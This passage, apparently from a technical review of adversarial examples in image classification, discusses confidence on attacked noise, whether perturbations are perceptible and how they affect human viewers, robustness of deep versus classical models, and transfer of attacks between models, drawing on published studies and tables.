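| Mean confidence of ordinary networks | Test images | Noise | Attacked noise | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The MNIST network was much less confident on valid noise than the 2014 Gaussian test would suggest, but the two tests used different networks and different noise. The attacked noise still did not look like a digit or an object, yet confidence on it was practically 100% for all four datasets.

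The last column shows whether an owner could stop the attack by rejecting low-confidence answers. A confidence cut-off low enough to keep 95% of the ordinary test images would also accept 99.2% of the attacked images on the MNIST network, and all of them on the other three. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen attacked image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 97% of the time. Rejecting low-confidence answers would remove barely misclassified images, but against this attack it would mostly remove ordinary images that are hard to classify.

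Rescaling the probabilities does not solve the problem. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017) describes MNIST networks with a test error rate of about 1.5%. The researchers chose the softmax scale so that average confidence matched accuracy on the test set. On real digits, errors became rarer as confidence rose, but one of these networks still had an average confidence of 98.5% on rubbish images.

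Changing the training works better. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly over all labels when shown noise, including noise altered to raise the networks' confidence. Error on ordinary test images hardly changed. The networks never saw an adversarial example in training, but their mean confidence on attacked test images still fell to 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 36.9% for SVHN. It fell less for MNIST and CIFAR-100, to about 86%.

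## What makes a perturbation imperceptible

The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues became famous partly because people could hardly see what had changed in its pictures. They called the perturbations "imperceptible" in the introduction and "hardly perceptible" in the abstract, but reported no test with viewers. They also assumed that such tiny changes do not normally alter the class of an image. Three properties therefore need separate definitions: the perturbation is small, people cannot see it, and it does not change the image's class.

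A perturbation is imperceptible if a person cannot tell the altered image from the original. It is label-preserving if a person gives both images the same label. It is small in norm if its size, measured by a norm such as L2 or L-infinity, is below a chosen limit. An imperceptible perturbation should also be label-preserving, because a person who cannot tell two images apart has no reason to label them differently. But a perturbation that is label-preserving or small in norm may still be easy to see.

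FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST is label-preserving but plainly visible. People can still read the digits, but grey speckle covers the background.

A perturbation with a small L2 norm can be visible if it is concentrated in one spot. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, asked people to strengthen a change to a photograph until they could just notice it. For a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels in the middle of a cat photograph, the median participant stopped at 35 brightness steps out of 255, which is an L2 norm of 2.3. Changing every pixel value in that photograph by one step gives nearly the same norm, 2.0, but is much harder to see.

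Conversely, a change can have a large norm and be almost invisible. If a 224 by 224 pixel picture of black and white vertical stripes, each 8 pixels wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, one column changes completely at each of the 27 boundaries between stripes. This changes 18,144 values by 1, so the L2 norm is about 135. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a norm of only 12. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight shifts and rotations of ordinary pictures.

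An adversarial example only has to preserve the image's true label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) describe the belief that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition as a common misunderstanding in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. If they were, none could fool a person, because changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives.

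### Why researchers use norms

Only people can judge whether a change to an image is visible or alters its label, but an attack may try thousands of candidate images, too many for people to check. Attacks therefore limit the norm of the change, which a computer can calculate instantly, and move any image that exceeds the limit back inside it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) describes the norm limit as a substitute that became customary because a definition based on human labels was too hard to work with.

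Goodfellow and colleagues justified their L-infinity limit by the precision of 8-bit files, but that argument covers only changes that rounding removes when the file is saved. Nobody can see those changes, but rounding also removes the attack. An attack that survives saving has to change some values by at least one 8-bit step, and most experiments allow several. Whether people can see changes of that size depends on human vision, not on the file's precision.

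Most researchers seem to have adopted pixel norms without asking whether they match human perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. About a fifth of those 27 assumed the match without evidence, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

A better distance formula might solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A perfect distance would always place pictures with the same human label closer together than pictures with different labels, so one could classify any new picture by storing one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. The proof concerns labels, so it does not rule out a good formula for whether people can see a change.

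Some researchers measure similarity with neural networks, which match human judgements better than norms do. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) finds that imperceptible perturbations can fool these measures too, often reversing which of two pictures is scored as more like a third. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses a person instead of a formula to judge similarity during the search, and the search needs only a few rounds.

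### How well norms predict what people notice

Sen and colleagues tested whether norms match human vision, using photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each altered in ten ways. If a norm did match, all the just-noticeable changes to one photograph would have the same size in that norm. Participants pressed a key to strengthen each change and could go back to see the original. The researchers enrolled 68 people and analysed the results of the 42 who passed every attention check.

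In one comparison, researchers changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size under every $p$-norm, because the norms ignore where a change occurs. Yet the median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the one around the eyes at 37, a difference that no choice of $p$ can account for.

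The norm with $p=3$ still varied considerably across the just-noticeable images, but less than the other measures tested, which included structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality, and distances between a network's internal features. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) also collected human ratings of adversarial images in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They conclude that the usual norms do not correlate with human judgement, and they tested fifteen possible replacements.

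Other studies measured how often people notice attacks of a given size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw one clean and four attacked versions of ten photographs. People did poorly when the perturbation limit was 1/255 or 2/255, but identified most attacked images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The paper suggests that 8/255, a common limit in robustness research, may produce changes too easy to notice.

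*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on vision-language models, reports much lower figures. Participants looked at 25 clean and 25 attacked pictures in random order and flagged 27.4% of the attacked ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The two studies used different attacks and pictures, and showing the same bird five times probably made comparison easier. Flagging rates also depend on how readily people call a picture altered, so a low rate alone does not mean a change is hard to see.

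The 2026 study also compared four attacks, all with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 altered pictures and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because people had to pick exactly half, these percentages measure how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not how often people would detect them. They show that attacks with the same L-infinity limit can differ greatly in visibility.

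By definition, imperceptibility has to be tested by comparing the perturbed image directly with the original. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports an experiment in which fifty people saw two pictures in quick succession, for a tenth of a second each, and said whether they were identical. For the perturbations labeled $\epsilon = 1$, designed to affect recorded brain sites rather than a classifier's label, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They might have done better with longer viewing.

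### When a change within the limit alters the label

A norm limit may also fail to preserve the label. Tramèr and colleagues showed this on MNIST by turning digits into other digits. For each image, their program searched for the closest image of a different class, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within the limit. They also made some images by hand. They counted an attempt as successful if at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label.

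| L-infinity limit | Digits relabelled, automatic method | Digits relabelled, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The larger limit is so permissive because pixel changes of that size can remove much of the contrast between ink and background. At 0.4, a black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.6, which leaves little difference between them. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square.

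The researchers then tested a network mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label for 87% of test images under any change within the 0.4 limit. The network agreed with people on only 60% of the digits altered by the automatic method and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but the original label was wrong when people saw a different digit.

Limiting the number of changed pixels has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) tested altered digits on 349 people, who classified 90% correctly when an attack's distortion was below about 14%, but only 71% above that. On photographs, an L2 limit can allow an entire object to change. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture at an L2 norm of 19. Changing every value in a 224 by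 224 pixel picture by about 12 steps gives the same norm.

Even a perturbation within 8/255 may not always preserve the label. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within that limit on a CIFAR-100 classifier and reports that the successful ones "not infrequently" had an effect on human perception similar to their effect on the classifier.

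### Do adversarial perturbations influence people?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed for networks also affect human viewers. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, and gave each network an initial layer that blurred the image much as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 steps on a 255-step scale, which people could notice but which generally left the object recognisable. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

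For comparison, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which preserved its size and texture but changed the test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one. In another condition, both answer choices were wrong, such as cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane. People chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make pictures harder to recognise.

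In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same first experiment, with matching numbers of participants. They found that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control, but caution that such large perturbations may have hidden important details. When other participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control.

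The researchers therefore ran three further experiments with smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps, and no time limit. Each had nearly 400 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class:

- In the first, one version of a cat, for example, was altered to look more like a cat to a network, and the other less.
- In the second, one version was altered towards a different class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
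- In the third, the two versions were altered towards two different wrong classes, and people had to decide, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

In all three experiments, participants favoured the same version as the networks. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they did so about 4 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and about 6 in the other two. The third experiment gives the best evidence that the perturbations carry information about a class, because people's choices within the same pair depended on which class they were asked about. A general preference for sharper or less distorted pictures could not explain this.

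The perturbations affected people much less than networks. With perturbations of 2 steps, people in the third experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to create the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. People also made few mistakes when they only had to name the object, even at 16 steps, so the perturbations preserved the label but still influenced choices. People may still have been able to see the perturbations, since participants in a control test for the second experiment judged the attacked versions more distorted than the flipped ones, although distortion did not explain their choices.

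Measured agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depends heavily on the test. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a network would give to an adversarial image. Many of their images were synthetic patterns or had obvious alterations. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell almost to chance.

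Perturbations affect people much more if they are made with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose from nine animal categories. The L2 limit was 30, or an average of about 20 steps per value. Random noise of that size does not stop people recognising the animal, and perturbations made with an ordinary network had little effect. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

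Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. But if a person sees a bird in an altered picture of a dog, the alteration has changed the correct label, and the network's answer of "bird" may be correct. These pictures are therefore stronger evidence that a change within a norm limit can alter an image's content than that people make the same mistakes as a network.

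### Robust classifiers and human categories

Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that networks trained to resist small perturbations respond to some of the same features as people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such networks also divide images into the same categories as people do. It used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

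The researchers generated pictures with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, rather than starting from photographs. They assigned each of two classifiers a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary search then adjusted the numbers until each classifier gave its assigned class a high probability. The researchers repeated this for every pair of classifiers and every combination of eight classes, and kept 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence, so every picture received ten judgements.

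On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

The four scores had to average 50% whatever people chose, however, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and each human choice matched exactly one of them. The informative result is that no classifier did much better than the others. In simulations, a classifier that shared people's categories scored about 86% on the same kind of test, which would have pushed the other classifiers well below 50%.

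Seventeen other robust classifiers avoid this problem because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to make robust classifiers disagree, so agreement may well be higher on ordinary photographs.

Reznik and colleagues do not regard this as a failure of adversarial training by its own standard. The training encourages a network to give the same label to pictures within 4/255 of each training photograph, but it gives no direct guidance beyond that distance, where the generated pictures were allowed to fall. A network can therefore be robust near photographs but, farther from them, place category boundaries where people would not. Among the seventeen classifiers, the researchers found no significant link between robust accuracy and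 agreement with people, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate one.

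## Are deep networks easier to fool than classical models?

Szegedy and colleagues claimed in 2013 that deep networks lack the smoothness that many kernel methods rely on, which suggests that deep networks are easier to fool than earlier models. Their paper does not test this idea, because it includes no kernel method.

Deep networks have that smoothness too, in the strict sense that their outputs change continuously with the input, so a small enough change to a confidently classified image cannot change its label. The 2013 finding is that a change can be too small for people to notice and still change the label. Comparing deep and classical models therefore requires measuring how much an image must change before each model changes its label.

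The 2013 paper also calculates an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can stretch the difference between two inputs. These limits range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues stress that such a large limit permits adversarial examples but does not prove that they exist.

A support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel has a limit of the same kind, but a smooth kernel does not by itself guarantee a robust classifier. The machine's score can change by at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/e}\,\sum_i|\alpha_i|$ per unit of distance. With $\gamma = 0.04$ and 1,000 stored examples of weight 1, this limit is about 172, so an input with a score of 1 is certain to keep its label only within a distance of 0.006.

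### Distances on handwritten digits

The 2013 paper compares small neural networks with linear classifiers on MNIST. For each model, it reports the average RMS distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Mean minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear softmax, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
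| Linear softmax, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder layer of 400 units, then softmax | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The two networks with two hidden layers take about as much distortion to fool as the most accurate linear model, one slightly more and the other slightly less, although they make less than a quarter as many test errors. The autoencoder model, whose hidden layer was first trained to reconstruct the images, takes about 40% more distortion to fool than that linear model.

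Weight decay penalizes large weights. Shrinking all of a linear model's weights and constants by the same factor would not move the boundary, so the increase from 0.062 to 0.14 must come from a change in the weights' relative sizes. A strong penalty pulls each class's weights towards the difference between that class's average image and the overall average. This moves the boundary further from typical digits, but the model then misclassifies a fifth of the test set.

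The paper does not say whether its averages include images that a model already misclassified, which need no distortion. If they do, the average for correctly classified images would be about 7% higher for the first linear model and 27% higher for the third. The search also slightly favours the networks, because it is close to exact for a linear model but may overstate the distortion needed to fool a network.

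The table therefore contains no evidence that adding hidden layers made these models much easier to fool. It covers only one dataset of small grey-scale images and includes no convolutional network, so the result may not apply to photographs.

### Flat gradients

In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks seemed harder to fool than support vector machines. Under a plain gradient-descent attack, their one-hidden-layer networks missed far less malware. This was because the sigmoid at the network's output multiplies the input gradient by $g(1-g)$, where $g$ is the output. If the sum entering the sigmoid is 7, $g$ is 0.9991 and the factor is 0.0009. If the sum is 10, the factor is 0.00005.

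The attack's steps had a fixed length, but a small gradient could end the attack early. For most malicious files, the score was so flat that the attack stopped after a few steps, with the file still far from the boundary.

The mimicry term, which pulls a file towards known legitimate ones, has its own gradient, so adding it let the attack keep moving, and many more files evaded detection. An attacker who knows the weights can more simply minimise the sum before the sigmoid. That sum crosses its threshold at the same inputs as the output does, but its gradient lacks the factor $g(1-g)$.

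Kernel machines can also have flat regions. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two radial-basis machines, one with $\gamma = 100$ and one with $\gamma = 10{,}000$, on a toy dataset with two features. Both classified the test data perfectly. Gradient descent easily crossed the first machine's boundary. On the second machine, attacks from the same starting points moved away from the boundary or took many more steps to reach it, because each stored example affected only its immediate surroundings and the score in between was almost flat.

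Han and Rubinstein saw the same effect on two sets of handwritten digits and on spam, where a small decrease in $\gamma$ could sharply raise the share of attacks that succeeded within 30 steps. They recommend a narrow kernel as a defence against gradient descent. This may not make the classifier robust, since an adversarial example may lie close by even if gradient descent cannot find it. For problems with more than two classes, they also built a more effective attack, which follows the gradient of the ratio between two classes' scores.

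### A perfect classifier that uses the wrong clue

Fawzi and colleagues ask how robust a given type of model could ever be. In their example, each square image contains one line, and the classifier must decide whether it is vertical or horizontal. Every pixel in the image is also brighter by a tiny amount $a$ if the line is vertical, and darker by $a$ if it is horizontal.

Take images of 28 by 28 pixels and let $a = 0.1/28$, or about 0.0036. The line has 28 pixels of brightness 1 and the background is 0, before the shift by $a$. A linear classifier can ignore the line's direction and add up the brightness:

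$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \frac{1}{28}\sum_i x_i - 1 .$$

For a vertical image the pixels sum to $28 + 784a = 30.8$, so the score is 0.1, and for a horizontal image it is −0.1. The classifier is always right, but its weight vector has length 1, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 is enough to reach the boundary. This changes each pixel by 0.0036, which is less than one step in an 8-bit file.

Better training cannot help. Fawzi and colleagues prove that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy on this task can have a larger average distance to the boundary. Their general result for two equally common classes is

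$$\rho_{\text{adv}} \le \tfrac12\lVert \mu_1-\mu_{-1}\rVert_2 + 4MR ,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the average images of the two classes, $M$ is the greatest length an image can have and $R$ is the error rate. If the averages are close together, an accurate linear classifier must be fragile. Here the lines cancel out in the averages, and only the difference in brightness remains.

A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead. Fawzi and colleagues work this out for images of 2 by 2 pixels. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the left column and $x_3$ and $x_4$ the right column, each from top to bottom. Their classifier is

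$$f_{\text{quad}}(x) = x_1x_2+x_3x_4-x_1x_3-x_2x_4 = (x_1-x_4)(x_2-x_3) .$$

It equals 1 for either vertical line and −1 for either horizontal line. Changing the overall brightness has no effect, because each bracket contains a difference between two pixels. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to make one of the brackets zero, which takes a change of length $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71.

The same idea works for larger images. The score is the sum of the squared column totals minus the sum of the squared row totals. On 28 by 28 images, it is 756 for every vertical line and −756 for every horizontal one, whatever the value of $a$. The boundary is $\sqrt{27/2}$, or about 3.7, away from each image, 37 times as far as for the linear classifier. An attacker who reaches it has faded the original line and added an equally strong pattern in the other direction, so a person would also find the picture ambiguous.

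In this example, a more flexible model is harder to fool because it can use a feature that people can see. With real images, a flexible model may not rely on such a feature. Fawzi and colleagues tested five support vector machines on two tasks, scaling every image to a length of 1.

| Support vector machine | 4s and 5s: test error | 4s and 5s: mean distance | Airplanes and cars: test error | Airplanes and cars: mean distance |
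|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic kernel | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic kernel | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Radial-basis, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| Radial-basis, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On digits, every kernel machine was more accurate and harder to fool than the linear one. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the kernels reduced the error but hardly changed how far an image had to move before the machine changed its answer. The average photograph was 0.39 away from the nearest one in the other class, and even the best machine changed its answer after less than a sixth of that distance. The distances measured for radial-basis machines may be too high, because the search followed gradients and can get stuck when the kernel is narrow.

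Fawzi and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one, two and three layers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, stopping training early where necessary so that all three had an error rate of about 35%. Adding a second layer clearly increased the distance to the decision boundary, but adding a third increased it little further. Widening a one-layer network made almost no difference.

On ImageNet, the predictions of two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, changed after a perturbation of about 0.3% of an image's norm, compared with 3% to 6% for the support vector machines on airplanes and cars. This comparison is unfair because ImageNet images are far larger and have a thousand possible labels instead of two.

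### Trees and nearest neighbours

Decision trees have no useful gradient, but their structure allows an exact search. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, studied models that add up the outputs of many trees. Each test in a tree compares one pixel with a threshold. Moving a pixel between two neighbouring thresholds doesn't change the model's output, so an optimal attack either leaves a pixel alone or moves it just past a threshold. The researchers represented each test by a yes-or-no variable and used a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest change to the image that flips the classification. This problem is NP-complete in the worst case, but the solver handled the ordinary models they tried.

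One study compared seven models on MNIST 2s and 6s, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. Boosted trees and a random forest had error rates of 0.25% or less, about the same as the neural network and the radial-basis machine. Yet the tree models took the smallest changes to fool under all four measures (L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity). The radial-basis machine appeared the hardest to fool. A network with three hidden layers was about as hard to fool as a shallow model built from linear pieces.

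The solver found exact minimum distances for the trees, the linear models and the shallow piecewise model. The network and the radial-basis machine required approximate searches, which can overstate the distance, so the top of the ranking is less certain. But the trees were still easier to fool than the shallow piecewise model, and the distances for both are exact.

Kantchelian and colleagues also trained boosted trees on more than 11 million altered digits, each with at most 28 changed pixels. Fooling this new model required changing more pixels than fooling any of the others. But it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees when the changes were measured by L1, L2 or L-infinity, so even the ranking of two closely related models can depend on the norm.

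The nearest-neighbour rule gives an input the label of the closest training image. If the closest training image of another class is a distance $D$ from training image $x$, then no perturbation of $x$ shorter than $D/2$ can change its label, because the altered image is still closer to $x$ than to any training image of another class.

Fawzi and colleagues measured both $D$ and the distances in the table on training images, so this guarantee can be compared with the results for the support vector machines above. Half the average $D$ is 0.36 for the digits, compared with 0.32 for the most robust support vector machine. For the photographs, the figures are about 0.2 and 0.06. By this measure, a rule that only stores its training set was over three times as robust on photographs as any of the support vector machines.

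The guarantee is weaker for a new image. If the closest training image of the correct class is a distance $s$ away, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only for perturbations smaller than $(D-s)/2$. For photographs, $s$ is often close to or greater than $D$, so the guarantee is small or absent. This is also why nearest neighbours on raw pixels classify photographs poorly.

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, tested the 1-nearest-neighbor classifier on 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Its average accuracy under attack was higher than that of TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training for neural networks. It was also more robust than almost all of the 69 networks they took from a public robustness leaderboard, when the perturbations differed slightly from those the networks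 had trained on.

### Kernel machines and networks on the same images

Direct comparisons disagree, partly because they use different classical models. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, compared a small convolutional network with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They tested each model only on images it had classified correctly before the attack. Under every attack they tried, the network still classified a larger share of these images correctly than either linear model did. The researchers warn that the linear models were much less accurate than the network on SVHN and CIFAR-10 even before the attacks. Many of the linear models' correct answers were probably already close to the decision boundary.

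The broadest comparison with kernel machines had the opposite result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared several types of kernel machine with fully connected and convolutional networks. The table shows three of their models on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST). Kernel ridge regression fits its scores by least squares, and the Laplacian kernel is less smooth than the radial-basis kernel. WideResNet is a convolutional network much larger than LeNet. All three models had ordinary training, without adversarial examples.

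| Dataset and L-infinity limit | LeNet | WideResNet | Laplacian kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 90.5% | 93.6% | 90.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | 26.9% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 30.4% |
| KMNIST, no attack | 95.5% | 98.6% | 92.6% |
| KMNIST, 8/255 | 87.3% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| KMNIST, 20/255 | 57.6% | 30.7% | 69.5% |
| QMNIST, no attack | 98.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
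| QMNIST, 8/255 | 96.4% | 98.3% | 96.5% |
| QMNIST, 20/255 | 79.7% | 75.9% | 89.6% |

On clothing, the kernel machine was by far the most accurate of the three models at a perturbation limit of 8/255. On characters and digits, WideResNet was still the most accurate at that limit, and the kernel machine led only under larger perturbations. Testing at a single limit could therefore support either conclusion.

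Yadav and colleagues also estimated the distance from individual images to the decision boundary. They used only images that every model classified correctly, which removes the problem of unequal accuracy. For most of these images, fooling kernel ridge regression took a larger perturbation than fooling an ordinary fully connected network.

On KMNIST, with perturbations of up to 40/255, the choice of loss affected accuracy under attack more than the choice between a kernel machine and a neural network. A radial-basis kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy when trained with logistic loss, but only 12.5% with squared loss and 16.2% as a support vector machine. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, though the perturbation limit was two and a half times the one it had trained for.

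The evidence from natural images is weaker. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes tested, by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under L2 attacks and better under L-infinity attacks. These results do not support the paper's broader claim that kernel machines were consistently more robust on CIFAR-10.

On SVHN, the best model was a kernel machine that learns which combinations of pixels matter. When it learned these combinations, its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 62.6% to 82.5%, but its accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 fell from 34.4% to 21.3%.

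Flat gradients could still explain part of the kernel machines' advantage. To check, Yadav and colleagues ran an attack that estimates the slope from changes in the model's output. It was weaker than their gradient attack on every type of model except an approximation of the Laplacian kernel built from random features, so the gradient attack had overstated that model's robustness. But the check changed each pixel by at most 0.001 to estimate the slope, so it would also stall on a wide flat region.

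Their attacks also maximised cross-entropy, which may not suit kernel ridge regression. These models are fitted to output a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. When there are ten classes with those scores, the cross-entropy gradient pushes up all nine wrong scores equally instead of concentrating on the highest one. An attack whose loss compares only the top two scores might find smaller perturbations.

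These results also do not fit the idea that smoothness itself protects kernel machines, since narrower kernels were more robust than smoother ones in the tests.

### What does differ

In these experiments, trees and linear models were often easier to fool than neural networks, while kernel machines and nearest neighbours were often harder to fool on simple images. Attacks on deep and classical models differ largely for reasons other than how easily the models are fooled.

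One difference is that an attacker who has found the right word or keyword counts must still build a real message or file that has them, whereas any set of pixel values within the valid range is already an image. All the image experiments above gave raw pixels to the classical models as well as the deep networks. Before deep learning, vision systems usually computed features such as colour histograms before classifying an image, so these experiments provide little evidence about how easily such systems could be fooled.

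A detector also has only one wrong label for each input, whereas the 2013 attack could push a photograph towards labels chosen from a thousand. This difference comes from the task rather than the type of model, since a linear model with ten classes has nine wrong labels for each input. The number of classes seems to affect robustness. When Sun and colleagues trained networks on more of the classes in a dataset, the networks generally became easier to fool.

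Because deep networks are highly accurate, their failures are also more surprising than those of a linear model that already misclassifies 7% of ordinary digits.

Robustness is also easier to measure for some models than for others. A formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary for a two-class linear model, and a solver can compute it exactly for many tree models. For deep networks and radial-basis machines, the search is non-convex and normally gives only an upper limit on that distance. Comparisons between the two groups therefore tend to overstate the robustness of the models that are harder to search.

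Finally, the models differ in how robust better training could make them. On the line task, no training method can move an accurate linear classifier's boundary further than 0.1 from the average image. A deep network can represent a robust solution, because it can approximate the classifier that compares rows with columns, but ordinary training does not reliably find one. Sun and colleagues found that networks with more filters resisted simple gradient attacks better, but not the stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner. Adversarial training did make a maxout network much harder to fool with FGSM, as described earlier.

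Kernel machines have enough capacity for this too, but training them against attacks is slow. On Fashion-MNIST, Yadav and colleagues trained LeNet adversarially in about 12 minutes on a single graphics processor. Their method for kernel machines took about 24 hours.

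## When one image fools several models

An adversarial example built against one model, the source, may also fool a different model, the target, which researchers call transfer. The two models may have different architectures, such as networks with different numbers of layers, be trained on different data, or belong to different families, such as a deep network and a decision tree. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also describes transfer between models that perform different tasks, such as outlining the objects in a picture and detecting them. Attacks that use a surrogate model depend on transfer, as Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attacks on PDF detectors did.

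The transfer rate is the share of the source model's adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies. The target also misclassifies some unaltered images, so the transfer rate is hard to interpret without the target's error rate on those images.

### The 2013 test across architectures

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer with the same six MNIST models whose minimum distortions they had compared. They altered training images until one model misclassified all of them, then gave the altered images to the other five. Each row of the table is a source model, and each column is a target model. The linear models differ in weight decay, and "100-100-10" is the network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs.

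| Source (RMS distortion) | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.0001 (0.062) | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, 0.01 (0.1) | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, 1 (0.14) | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100-10 (0.058) | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
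| 200-200-10 (0.065) | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
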